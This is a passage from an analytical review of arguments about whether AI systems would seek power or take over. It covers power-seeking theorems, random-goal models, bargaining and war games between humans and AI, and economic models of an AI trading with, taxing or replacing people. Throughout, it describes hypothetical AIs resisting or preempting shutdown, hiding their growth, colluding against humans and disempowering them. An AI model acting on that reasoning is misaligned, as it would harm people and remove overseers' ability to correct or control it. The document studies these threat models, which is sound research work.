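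He also thinks the same mathematics offers an easy way out of the danger. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among its states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten of the 15 states where the robot can end up, the highest reward is in Dreamland in two-thirds of the shufflings. The reasoning that led us to expect most agents to avoid shutdown should now lead us to expect most agents to enter Dreamland.

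A defender could accept this, but then developers could make AIs safe by teaching them about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would value the ten states about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but he points out that anyone who gives it can no longer predict behaviour by counting states. If ten sheep-counting states may be worth no more to an agent than one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

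The defender might reply that differences between states of the outside world matter to an agent, while differences between ways of counting sheep do not. This is plausible for an agent that cares about the outside world, such as a paperclip maximiser. But it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to require no such assumption.

Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about shuffled rewards don't tell us how it will behave. He imagines meeting an old lady and valuing the outcomes in which he helps, robs, blackmails or murders her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Those four values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime is the best option. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that he would become more dangerous if we thought of more crimes.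 His upbringing and his ability to learn made some values far more likely than others, and he expects the same of a superintelligent AI, even if its training is imperfect.

### The best defence of the theorem

The theorem was partly a reply to critics who thought people feared power-seeking AI only because they imagined machines to be like humans. It is a good reply, because the robot in the hallway has no survival instinct or love of control, yet most reward functions give it a reason not to shut down.

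Turner and Tadepalli also extend the result beyond perfect decision-making, to a range of decision procedures they call retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes. The range runs from optimal choice to random choice and includes agents that learn from experience. A robot that picked one of the six places at random would end up in the right room half the time, as the optimal robot does across all the shufflings.

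Turner and colleagues also anticipated the objection about training. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we shouldn't expect a random one, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. On this reading, we can use the theorem to estimate how strongly designers must influence the outcome. For the robot in the hallway to be as likely to shut down as not, each shuffling that favours shutdown would have to be five times as likely as each of the others. If only one reward function in a million favours shutdown, the designers have to make each one that does about a million times as likely as each of the others.

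Training often has this much influence. Nearly all possible settings of a language model's internal numbers would produce gibberish, yet developers reliably find settings that produce sentences. So the count shows that a willingness to be switched off probably won't arise by accident, but not that developers will fail to produce it.

Turner has become more cautious about applying the theorem. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) took his results to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. But after a conference accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), he and his co-authors updated it to point out that optimal policies can be quite unlike the ones real systems learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites the theorem in support of its argument, acknowledges that Turner has argued that trained policies don't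 optimise reward. If he is right, the goals a trained AI might have aren't the same as the possible reward functions.

### Gallow: random desires

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would choose if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He grants Bostrom this assumption, though many critics reject it. On this assumption, we have no reason to expect Sia to like any one outcome more than another. Her liking for an outcome is as likely to be above average by a given amount as below average by the same amount, and knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

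If Sia's desires are chosen at random, she is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off choice between two. This holds even if one option is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. The result is less surprising given that Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets a result as well as about the result itself. For example, she may want digits of pi but not want to interrupt her calculations to take over the planet.

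With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose the value she places on each outcome is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of an option that leads to one certain outcome has the same standard deviation. An option that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability is worth the average of two draws, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71. An option whose value varies more is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

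It isn't clear that this bias favours seeking power. Sia may not know what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, so increasing her intelligence could leave more to chance. A plan to exterminate people would depend on how they responded, which might be very hard to predict.

Gallow finds two further biases when one choice leads to another. Sia tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later. If she can take only one of five different prizes, offered on successive days, the first will be her favourite one time in five, so she will probably wait. She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will choose freely between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will take the first prize if she changes them. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes. Changing them leads to a third outcome, in which she has the first prize and different desires. If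 her present desires are random, the best of the three outcomes is one of the first two in two cases out of three.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The bias he does find favours options that might lead to more choices, even over options that guarantee survival, as he shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, she is much more likely to play if she commits to a whole plan at the start, because so many of the possible plans begin with playing.

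Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. Even if Sia strongly preferred to have more choices later, she might not remove humans, because other agents tend to force her to make decisions and a world without them might offer her fewer choices.

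Gallow's result is a serious problem for the claim that ignorance about an AI's goals is enough to predict that it will seek resources, but less of a problem for arguments about a particular opportunity. A takeover that was sure to succeed would probably open up far more later choices than it closed, and the bias Gallow identifies towards options that leave more later choices would then favour it.

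### Tarsney: when options can be ranked by power

Tarsney studies how much the opportunity matters. He defines an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about, and treats the agent as more powerful when that set is larger. He too assumes that the agent's goals are random and that it maximises expected value, but not that its attitudes to different outcomes are independent.

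In the simplest case, an agent in the strong position can do everything it could do in the weak one, and more. It then never does worse there than in the weak position, and a random agent is more likely than not to choose the strong one. Tarsney thinks survival is roughly like this. If a living agent can get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, it loses nothing by staying alive.

If the strong position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, every agent with any preferences will choose it. Suppose there are three outcomes. From the weak position, the agent can make any one of them 50% likely, with the other two at 25% each. From the strong position, it can make any one 80% likely, with the other two at 10% each, so it does better there whatever it wants.

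An agent would even accept some risk of ending up with nothing to reach the strong position. If it cares about only one of the three outcomes, its chance of getting that outcome is 80% in the strong position and 50% in the weak one, so it would accept a risk of up to 37.5% (0.625 × 80% = 50%). If it is happy with two of the three outcomes, its chances are 90% and 75%, so it would accept a risk of only up to about 17%.

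But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of ability. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome 25% likely, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

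| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | about 92% |
| Likes only one of the ten | about 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

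The difficulty disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can guarantee the outcome it likes most, so no position is better for any agent. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, and Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents of this kind unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power had very serious downsides. The convergence thesis would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where nobody could hope for anything like absolute power and trying for it was dangerous.

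This agrees with Carlsmith's analysis of easy takeovers, although Tarsney reaches it in a different way. It also explains why the two sides can both be right about their own examples. Bostrom was thinking of an AI with a decisive advantage, while most of the everyday decisions critics mention involve trade-offs between kinds of power.

### Counting plans instead of goals

Some defenders of the case for takeover count plans rather than goals. They argue that most of the plans that would accomplish an extremely hard task, such as curing every kind of cancer within a year, would be dangerous, because they would involve gathering enormous resources and overcoming anything in the way, and few would happen to include careful protection for people. On this view, the danger comes from the task, so even an AI with a harmless goal could be a threat.

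This version has the advantage of not assuming that developers give an AI random desires. But it faces the objection in the title of an online essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. We can't infer which plan an AI will carry out from which plans exist unless we also assume something about how it chooses. That assumption is about the AI's psychology, in the broad sense of whatever makes it select one plan over another.

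Suppose that 1,000 plans would work and 990 of them are dangerous. An AI that picked one at random would pick a dangerous plan 99% of the time. An AI that discarded the dangerous plans before choosing would never pick one. An AI that kept them, but was a thousand times as likely to pick any given harmless plan as any given dangerous one, would pick a harmless plan about 91% of the time. Similarly, most ways of destroying a tumour would kill the patient, but surgeons don't choose among them at random.

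The count also depends on how finely we distinguish plans. We could double the number of harmless plans by adding a version of each in which the AI paints the laboratory blue. This is the Dreamland problem applied to plans instead of states.

An AI might still choose a harmful plan. If harmless plans were rare and hard to find, and developers rewarded success without looking closely at the method, training might well favour AIs that used dangerous ones. Some tasks might have no harmless plan, and then only an AI willing to refuse or fail would be safe. These worries are reasonable, but counting plans can't settle them because they concern particular tasks and training methods.

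### The premises that remain unproved

The theorems mostly assume the planning premise, because they describe agents that already choose good means to their goals. They also assume much of the lasting-goals premise, because they model the agent as patient or as having preferences only about final outcomes. Gallow's finding about desires offers some independent support for the idea that an agent would keep its goals.

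The theorems do not support the serious-misalignment and weak-inhibition premises. An agent with random goals would usually lack any special concern for people, but that follows from choosing its goals at random. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but says that if we know nothing about its preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Developers are trying to produce that aversion, though, and experiments are needed to find out how well they succeed.

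On the opportunity premise, Turner and colleagues say their agents would generally stop us from deactivating them "if physically possible", but we can't use the theorem to determine when it would be possible. Tarsney comes closest to supporting the no-better-alternative premise, but only for an agent that is close to absolute power and has poor enough prospects without it.

The catastrophic-result premise is also open, partly because one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't give way, power must be at least partly competitive. Tarsney leaves open when agents with many different goals would have reason to disempower the others.

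## Economic models: when seeking power becomes attack or predation

Economists and political scientists have long studied when people and states take things by force rather than trade for them. Several writers have applied that work to AI. Their models compare what an AI could gain by fighting or stealing with what it could gain by working, trading or bargaining, so they mainly concern the no-better-alternative premise.

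### Working for a living

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to get a job than to attempt a takeover. A paperclip maximiser could work for a company and spend its wages on paperclips, and its employer would gain too. They could trade without sharing any values, as a restaurant's owner and most of its customers do. An AI that was far more skilled than anyone else would earn far more. A takeover attempt might fail, and people might then shut the AI down. Even planning one is dangerous, because somebody may discover the plan, and each ally the AI recruits makes that more likely. Barnett has still put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if AI transforms the economy this century.

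If he is right about the AI's prospects, a case for takeover has to show that the AI would gain more from takeover than by lawful means, not just that takeover is possible. One of his critics replied that the AI could easily gain more. Suppose it can buy 10¹⁸ paperclips with its wages but could make 10²² if it ruled the world. It would then prefer a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. If it valued every paperclip equally and failure meant only ending up with none, it would prefer takeover at any chance of success above 0.01%.

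Barnett answered that he saw no reason to expect such a large gap, since the ability to use force doesn't make force profitable. The critic also assumes that the last paperclip matters to the AI as much as the first. If the AI valued each tenfold increase equally, its wages would be worth 18 to it and world rule 22. If failure left it with a single paperclip, worth 0, it would need a chance of success above 18/22, or about 82%, for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile.

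People may also have little left to sell once AIs do most work better and more cheaply. Barnett doesn't think people would need to sell their labour, because they start out owning nearly everything and could live on investments and government benefits, as retired people do. He gives two reasons why AIs would leave this wealth alone. They would inherit human laws and customs, and they would know that newer models would one day make them obsolete too, which gives them a reason to oppose a general practice of robbing the old and vulnerable.

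The second reason is weaker than it looks. An AI that learned how to build successors loyal to itself would no longer need to fear them, so the chain of mutual protection could end with that generation. AIs could also agree to respect one another's property without respecting ours. Barnett distinguishes theft by one AI, which the police and courts would punish, from seizure by AIs as a group, which he expects social norms to prevent. But a norm restrains a selfish agent only if somebody can punish it for breaking the norm. If people can't, other AIs must, and they might collude instead. People could try to keep several different AIs in the hope that at least one would report a plot, but they would then have to tell true reports from false ones, which might be very difficult when every AI involved was cleverer than they were.

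Barnett is right to compare takeover with earning income lawfully, a comparison missing from the paperclip story. But his argument depends on a balance of power in which breaking the rules brings heavy losses, and it is less clear what happens if that balance is uneven or changing.

### Why there is usually something to bargain over

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so whatever the result, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting. To explain a war, we therefore have to explain both why a leader might expect to gain by fighting and why the two sides couldn't find a deal they both preferred.

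In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to an AI and humanity. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, and let a and h be the costs of fighting to the AI and to humans, as fractions of what is at stake. The AI expects p − a from a war and humans expect 1 − p − h. If x is the AI's share in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement when

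p − a < x < p + h

The range has a width of a + h, so some deal is available as long as fighting costs something. But the AI will accept nothing below p − a, so people can keep at most 1 − p + a, the AI's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
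| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A dominant AI would still have a reason to bargain, but it would offer humans very little. That might be enough if the two sides were dividing a galaxy, but not if they were dividing the Earth. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the Earth's land, not counting cropland.

Fearon measures the cost of war, *a*, relative to what a side hopes to win. For an AI that wanted other galaxies, *a* might be close to zero even if the war wrecked half the Earth.

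The result depends on three assumptions. The sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other with something else. And they must not be gamblers, who would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a certain half. Fearon thinks few leaders have been gamblers, with Hitler a possible exception. An AI could easily be one if its only project needed nearly all the available energy, because half might be no use to it.

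### How the bargain disappears

When both sides are optimistic about winning, there can be no deal that both prefer to war. If each side in the $100 example is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Fearon points out that rational opponents could in principle avoid this by sharing what they know. They often don't, because a side that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, so neither can trust what the other says. Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. An AI that had found a way into military computers couldn't prove it without prompting people to fix the vulnerability.

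Fearon's other main explanation is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. There may be a deal that both prefer to war but that one of them will want to break later. He argues that rational states fight preventive wars because of this inability to commit, not because of a shift in power by itself.

Suppose an AI is growing stronger. Some resources will yield 100 units this year and 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both years' output, and each side loses 20 units whenever they fight. The AI has a 20% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year.

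If humans attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 units, and the AI can expect 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Both would do better under a deal that gave humans 75 units each year and the AI 25, for totals of 150 and 50. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 units from a war, so it would no longer accept 25, and humans could keep at most 30. Even if the AI gave humans all 100 units this year, their total would be at most 130, less than the 140 they can expect from attacking now.

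So humans attack, even though the AI would gladly have accepted the deal and kept it if it could have bound its future self. An AI that expected this attack might attack first or hide how fast it was improving.

A peaceful deal would be possible if the AI's chance of winning grew more slowly. If it rose only to 60%, the AI would demand 40 units next year, and humans could get up to 100 + 60 = 160 units by waiting. With these numbers, some peaceful deal is possible as long as the AI's chance of winning next year is below 80%.

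An AI can also be the side whose relative power is declining, as when its developers plan to replace it with a model that has different goals. When an AI is still weak enough to switch off, a preventive "war" may just mean switching it off. People would lose the AI's services, but no one would die.

### Goldstein on war between humans and AIs

The philosopher Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, argues that information failures and broken commitments are especially likely between humans and AIs. He considers AIs with broadly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. They could fight a war without having a government. AIs living inside human states might start a civil war, perhaps as guerrillas who did little more than disrupt the authorities.

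Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. We can't convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory. Much of the fighting might be over information and computer networks, where there is little past experience to learn from. Biological weapons that kill people would not harm software. Nobody can determine an AI's plans by examining its internal workings, and an AI may behave differently in a new situation than it did in tests.

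But he recognises that it could be hard for both sides in the same way, and then they might still agree on the odds. He therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people, both sides may bluff, and people may be overconfident. For example, somebody who thinks of AIs as tools will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and won't consider making them an offer. Overconfidence seems the most convincing reason, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how future AIs will think.

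Goldstein expects AIs to gain power quickly, which makes the commitment problem in the worked case above a practical concern. Developers keep adding data and computing power, which improves AIs fairly predictably. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because they leave less time to adjust the bargain.

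Some disputes would be about power itself. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger in the next negotiation, and if it agrees to have an off switch, it becomes weaker. Either concession changes what each side can demand afterwards, which makes compromise harder than it would be over money.

He also worries about how a war would escalate. In his example game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so they need some way to know where the limits are. Human enemies have often used obvious ones, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and other weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians for us to spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres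 might be in the middle of human cities.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each problem:

- For information failures, better measurement of AI abilities, research into how AIs work internally, war games that include AIs, and AIs that weigh evidence more as people do.
- For shifts in power, a cap on how fast AI abilities grow and limits on AIs improving other AIs.
- For missing limits, more similarity between the two sides, for example by separating civilian from military AIs or giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

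He also suggests trading more with AIs, including them in democratic institutions, and building them in varied ways to make it harder for them to act together.

The remedies are not all compatible. Giving AIs their own territory might help them and humans agree on limits to a war, but it would also give the AIs a base for fighting one. Making every AI reason like a person might help AIs reach agreement with people, and also with each other. The cap on growth has the clearest support from the bargaining model, but it requires rival companies and governments to trust one another to obey it, and they face a commitment problem too.

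### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer may alter or delete it at will. A company has a strong reason to do so if the AI's goals only partly match its own, since an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 80% is worth much more to it than one with 40% overlap. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist. If it resists, governments will probably side with the company, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

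They model this as a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or tries to destroy or permanently disempower it. The numbers below are invented but match the structure of their game. Humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players harm themselves because neither can rely on the other.

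Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. They also think promising it a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough, because people couldn't convince an AI that they would keep the promise as AIs grew more capable, and such a right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off.

They propose giving AIs the basic private rights that companies have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power for its own purposes. Courts could not enforce a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They could enforce billions of small contracts, each of which would leave both parties a little better off, and a war would end all of these contracts.

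The gains from trade add to the payoff for mutual peace. If trade adds 1, peace is worth 4 to each side, but attacking a peaceful opponent still pays 5, so each side still does better by attacking. If trade adds 7, peace is worth 10 and neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, because attacking would then pay 1 and staying peaceful would pay 0. When the gains are this large, the rights turn the dilemma into a game in which either peace or war can last, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

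Large gains from peace make it less sensitive to suspicion. Let q be the chance that the other side will attack. When peace is worth 10, holding back is worth 10(1 − q) and attacking is worth q + 5(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is below 5/6. When peace is worth only 6, holding back is better only if q is below 1/2.

So the proposal needs AIs and humans to have a great deal to offer each other. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better at every kind of work, because an AI's time might be so valuable that leaving some jobs to people would make economic sense. They also limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which would have a chance against humanity but could not be sure of winning. An AI that could reliably overpower everyone might not need anything from people or have any reason to fear them.

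Critics object that the game has only two players. A real AI would face companies and governments with different interests, and there may be many AIs too. Salib and Goldstein's own account of the danger depends on a division among humans. The company gets most of the benefit of switching off a misaligned AI while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation, so it might take a gamble that humanity as a whole wouldn't. The AIs could be divided too, since one that learned of a planned attack might report it for a reward, and the plotters would have to allow for that.

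Salib and Goldstein reply that political scientists often treat a whole state as one player, and that millions of copies of one AI with identical goals really would act as a single agent if they could coordinate. They also think the first human-level AI might draw investment away from any others, but this is doubtful because they describe several companies racing to build such systems. Adding players gives the parties more possible allies, but it also adds people and machines whose rash decisions could start a war, so it doesn't always make peace more likely.

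### Stealing, taxing or trading

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that is far too strong for people to fight and gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which require zinc in this example. People own the zinc and produce more of it. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

Thompson starts with an easier case, in which a government can still punish the AI. The AI trades as long as the threat of punishment is believable, and the threat is believable if people would lose more by letting a theft go than by punishing it. He then removes people's defences one at a time.

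In the next case, nobody can punish the AI, but other equally strong AIs control other areas. If the local AI steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's area, where they will lose less. The AI might therefore "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it gets in each later period if people have left. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value that the AI puts on a gain next period compared with the same gain now. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI skims if

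δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With invented values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, δ has to be at least 60/90, or about 67%, for the AI to take some of what people have in every period. A less patient AI takes all of it at once.

Thompson then supposes that one AI rules everybody, or that the AIs collude, so people have nowhere to go. The condition for restraint stays the same, but s now falls because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. The AI does better to tax them and leave them enough to keep working. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who have an interest in their subjects' prosperity if they expect to keep taxing it. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

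In the last case, the AI has only one chance to steal, so it has no future income to protect. But people move first, and if they produce only enough to live on, there is hardly anything to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It does so if the later value of the zinc, discounted for the delay, is at least what it would get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays as long as it values later gains at 60% or more of present ones.

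| Case | If the AI is patient enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | People stay and suffer a moderate loss in every period | People lose everything once, then suffer smaller losses under a rival |
| One ruler | People pay a moderate tax in every period | People lose everything, then everything they go on to produce |
| No long-term stake | The AI pays in advance and people gain from trade | The AI ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

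When a government can make a believable threat, people get the full gains from trade however patient the AI is.

Thompson says people do worse in each case than in the one before. His payoffs don't support this in the last case, where people who trade with a patient AI get as much as they did when they could punish it. The last case also differs from the single-ruler case in more than the AI's stake in the future. With a single ruler, he assumes that the AI gets more by robbing impoverished people than by trading with them, but in the last case he assumes the opposite. If robbing them were still better, the AI wouldn't pay in advance.

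The last case also assumes that people can refuse to produce more than they need. An AI that powerful could threaten to kill anyone who refused. Thompson discusses slavery only in connection with the single ruler. He says a patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education if that raised their output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. This would protect people somewhat, but most people would call such a world a catastrophe.

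In that case, an AI takeover has already happened, because one AI controls everyone and nobody can remove it. Thompson's model therefore gives a reason to think that a takeover might not lead to extermination, but no reason to think that an AI wouldn't take over.

### When people are worth less than what they use

Everything after the first case in Thompson's model relies on people producing something the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. It would then gain by leaving the zinc to people.

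Comparative advantage is a good reason to think human work would be worth something to an AI, but not that it would be worth as much as the land, energy and materials that keep people alive. Suppose someone's work is worth $5 a day to the AI, but the farmland that feeds them would yield $50 a day if the AI covered it with solar panels. The AI gains from the work, but it would gain more if the person weren't there. We can use comparative advantage to work out how to divide tasks among existing workers, but not whether the AI would want to keep them.

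We can test Thompson's model by letting the AI replace people with machines. It takes everything once and then gets R in each later period from the resources people used to occupy. R takes the place of s in his condition, so the AI goes on taxing people only if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − R)

The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40.

| Machines' output per period (R) | Patience needed for the AI to keep people |
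|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 39 | 98% |
| 50 | no amount is enough |

Once machines yield more than the tax does, patience no longer protects people, because a more patient AI cares more about the extra output it would get in all the later periods. If human work becomes worthless, T is zero, and the AI takes whatever people own that it can use.

Resistance might still protect people. Suppose R is 50 and the AI loses K units to resistance in the first period if it removes people. With δ at 0.9, taxing forever is worth 40/0.1 = 400, while replacing people is worth 100 + 0.9 × 50/0.1 − K = 550 − K, so K must exceed 150 to deter the AI. With δ at 0.99, the figures are 4,000 and 5,050 − K, so K must exceed 1,050, or about 26 periods' worth of tax.

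A little concern for people would also lead the AI to keep them. In this example, an AI that valued their continued existence at more than 10 units per period would keep them if it was patient enough, even though machines were more productive. But Thompson's AI has no such concern, and neither does any AI that fits the strongest form of the serious-misalignment premise.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the damage were worse. But it isn't clear what they could pay with. If the AI has no use for anything they own or make, they have nothing to offer, and if it does want something, it may be able to take it.

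### When each choice pays

An AI that cares only about its own goals does better by trading than by attacking when people or other AIs could make it lose a lot in an attack and people supply something it couldn't get with fewer resources without them. Both sides also have to expect the bargain to last, which is easier if neither is about to become much stronger. The AI does better by attacking if it can win with small losses and has a more productive use for the resources people consume. A much weaker AI can also do better by attacking if it expects people to switch it off or replace it whatever it does.

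Predation lies between the two. The AI uses force or threats to take what people make, but keeps them alive to make more. This benefits the AI when it is strong enough to ignore people's objections but still gains more from their work than from their absence.

One AI could pass through all of these situations as it improved. It might do business honestly for years because that was profitable, then start taking what it wanted once nobody could stop it, and finally get rid of people when machines could do their work with fewer resources. Contracts and property rights could make the first stage safer and perhaps longer. People's survival in the last stage would depend on what the AI cared about besides its income.

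## Comparisons: humans, companies and other species

Nobody has seen how a superintelligent AI would treat people, so both sides of the debate look at cases where powerful agents already exist alongside weaker ones with different goals. People live alongside more powerful people, companies and governments, and animals live alongside people. These cases are relevant to different premises, and AIs may differ from the agents in all of them.

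### People who leave each other alone

Barnett thinks a common form of the argument for AI takeover proves too much. If powerful agents always had good reason to attack anyone who didn't fully share their values, there would have been far more violent takeovers. His own values differ from nearly everyone else's, yet the rest of the world hasn't attacked him. Even when one side is much stronger, the two often trade peacefully. Small countries and retired people mostly keep what they own, although others are strong enough to take it.

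This is good evidence that power and different values aren't enough to make attack the best option, so a case for takeover needs the premise that no alternative is better. One of Barnett's critics replied that people's values differ only moderately. Most people care less about a stranger than about themselves, but few want the stranger to suffer, and an AI might have much less in common with us than we have with each other.

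Barnett's own experience is weaker evidence, because hardly anyone gets a good chance to seize power. Suppose 50 people in a country of 50 million get one. There will be 5 attempts if a tenth of them would take it, and 50 if all of them would. Either way, more than 49.9 million people never try, so their good behaviour can't help us estimate what share of people would take such a chance.

Carlsmith's example of a billion-dollar cheque across the street suggests that people may also leave power alone because getting it takes too much effort. Grace similarly says that she would like some good romance, and that ruling the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but that it takes absurdly more effort than finding romance is worth. She asks whether takeover would be so much easier for an AI that it would change from an absurd option to obviously the best one.

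But nobody loses anything when someone picks up Carlsmith's cheque. To find out whether character restrains people as well as difficulty, we would have to ask how many would pick it up if the money came out of their neighbours' savings. Presumably fewer would, but not so few that we could rely on character to restrain people.

Coups are a closer comparison, because the people who attempt them often have a real chance of success. Most countries have an army that could overthrow the government, and in most years most armies don't try. But many armies have tried, and some elected leaders have made themselves dictators, so the weak-inhibition premise is true of some people who get the opportunity. A dictator still needs soldiers and officials who will obey, and any of them might refuse or change sides. An AI that could run its own weapons and factories wouldn't depend on their obedience.

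### The drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador think people fear AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that intelligence doesn't create this desire any more than horns do. We associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain social dominance. AIs didn't evolve by natural selection and needn't have a survival instinct.

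LeCun and Zador use examples of other intelligent animals to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

The difference in behavior between male and female elephants does show that intelligence isn't enough to produce a struggle for dominance. But LeCun and Zador also explain that the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Male elephants seek dominance where it benefits them, and the instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect the same of an AI.

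In the exchange that followed, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell replied that an AI doesn't need a drive to dominate. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and which has a button that disables a nearby person who might switch it off. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance that the person switches it off is ε, the robot's expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − ε if it doesn't. It therefore presses the button however small ε is, without any hatred or survival instinct.

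Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, and LeCun that only a very stupid designer would leave out a penalty for harming people. We can add both to the example. Let r be the chance that retaliation stops the robot before it delivers the coffee, and k the penalty it attaches to disabling someone. It now presses the button only if

r + k < ε

If the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, either a 2% risk of retaliation or a penalty worth a fiftieth of a cup of coffee is enough to deter the robot. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. So Russell's example works only if it assumes the opportunity and weak-inhibition premises, and the robot would be much more dangerous if the lasting-goals premise also held.

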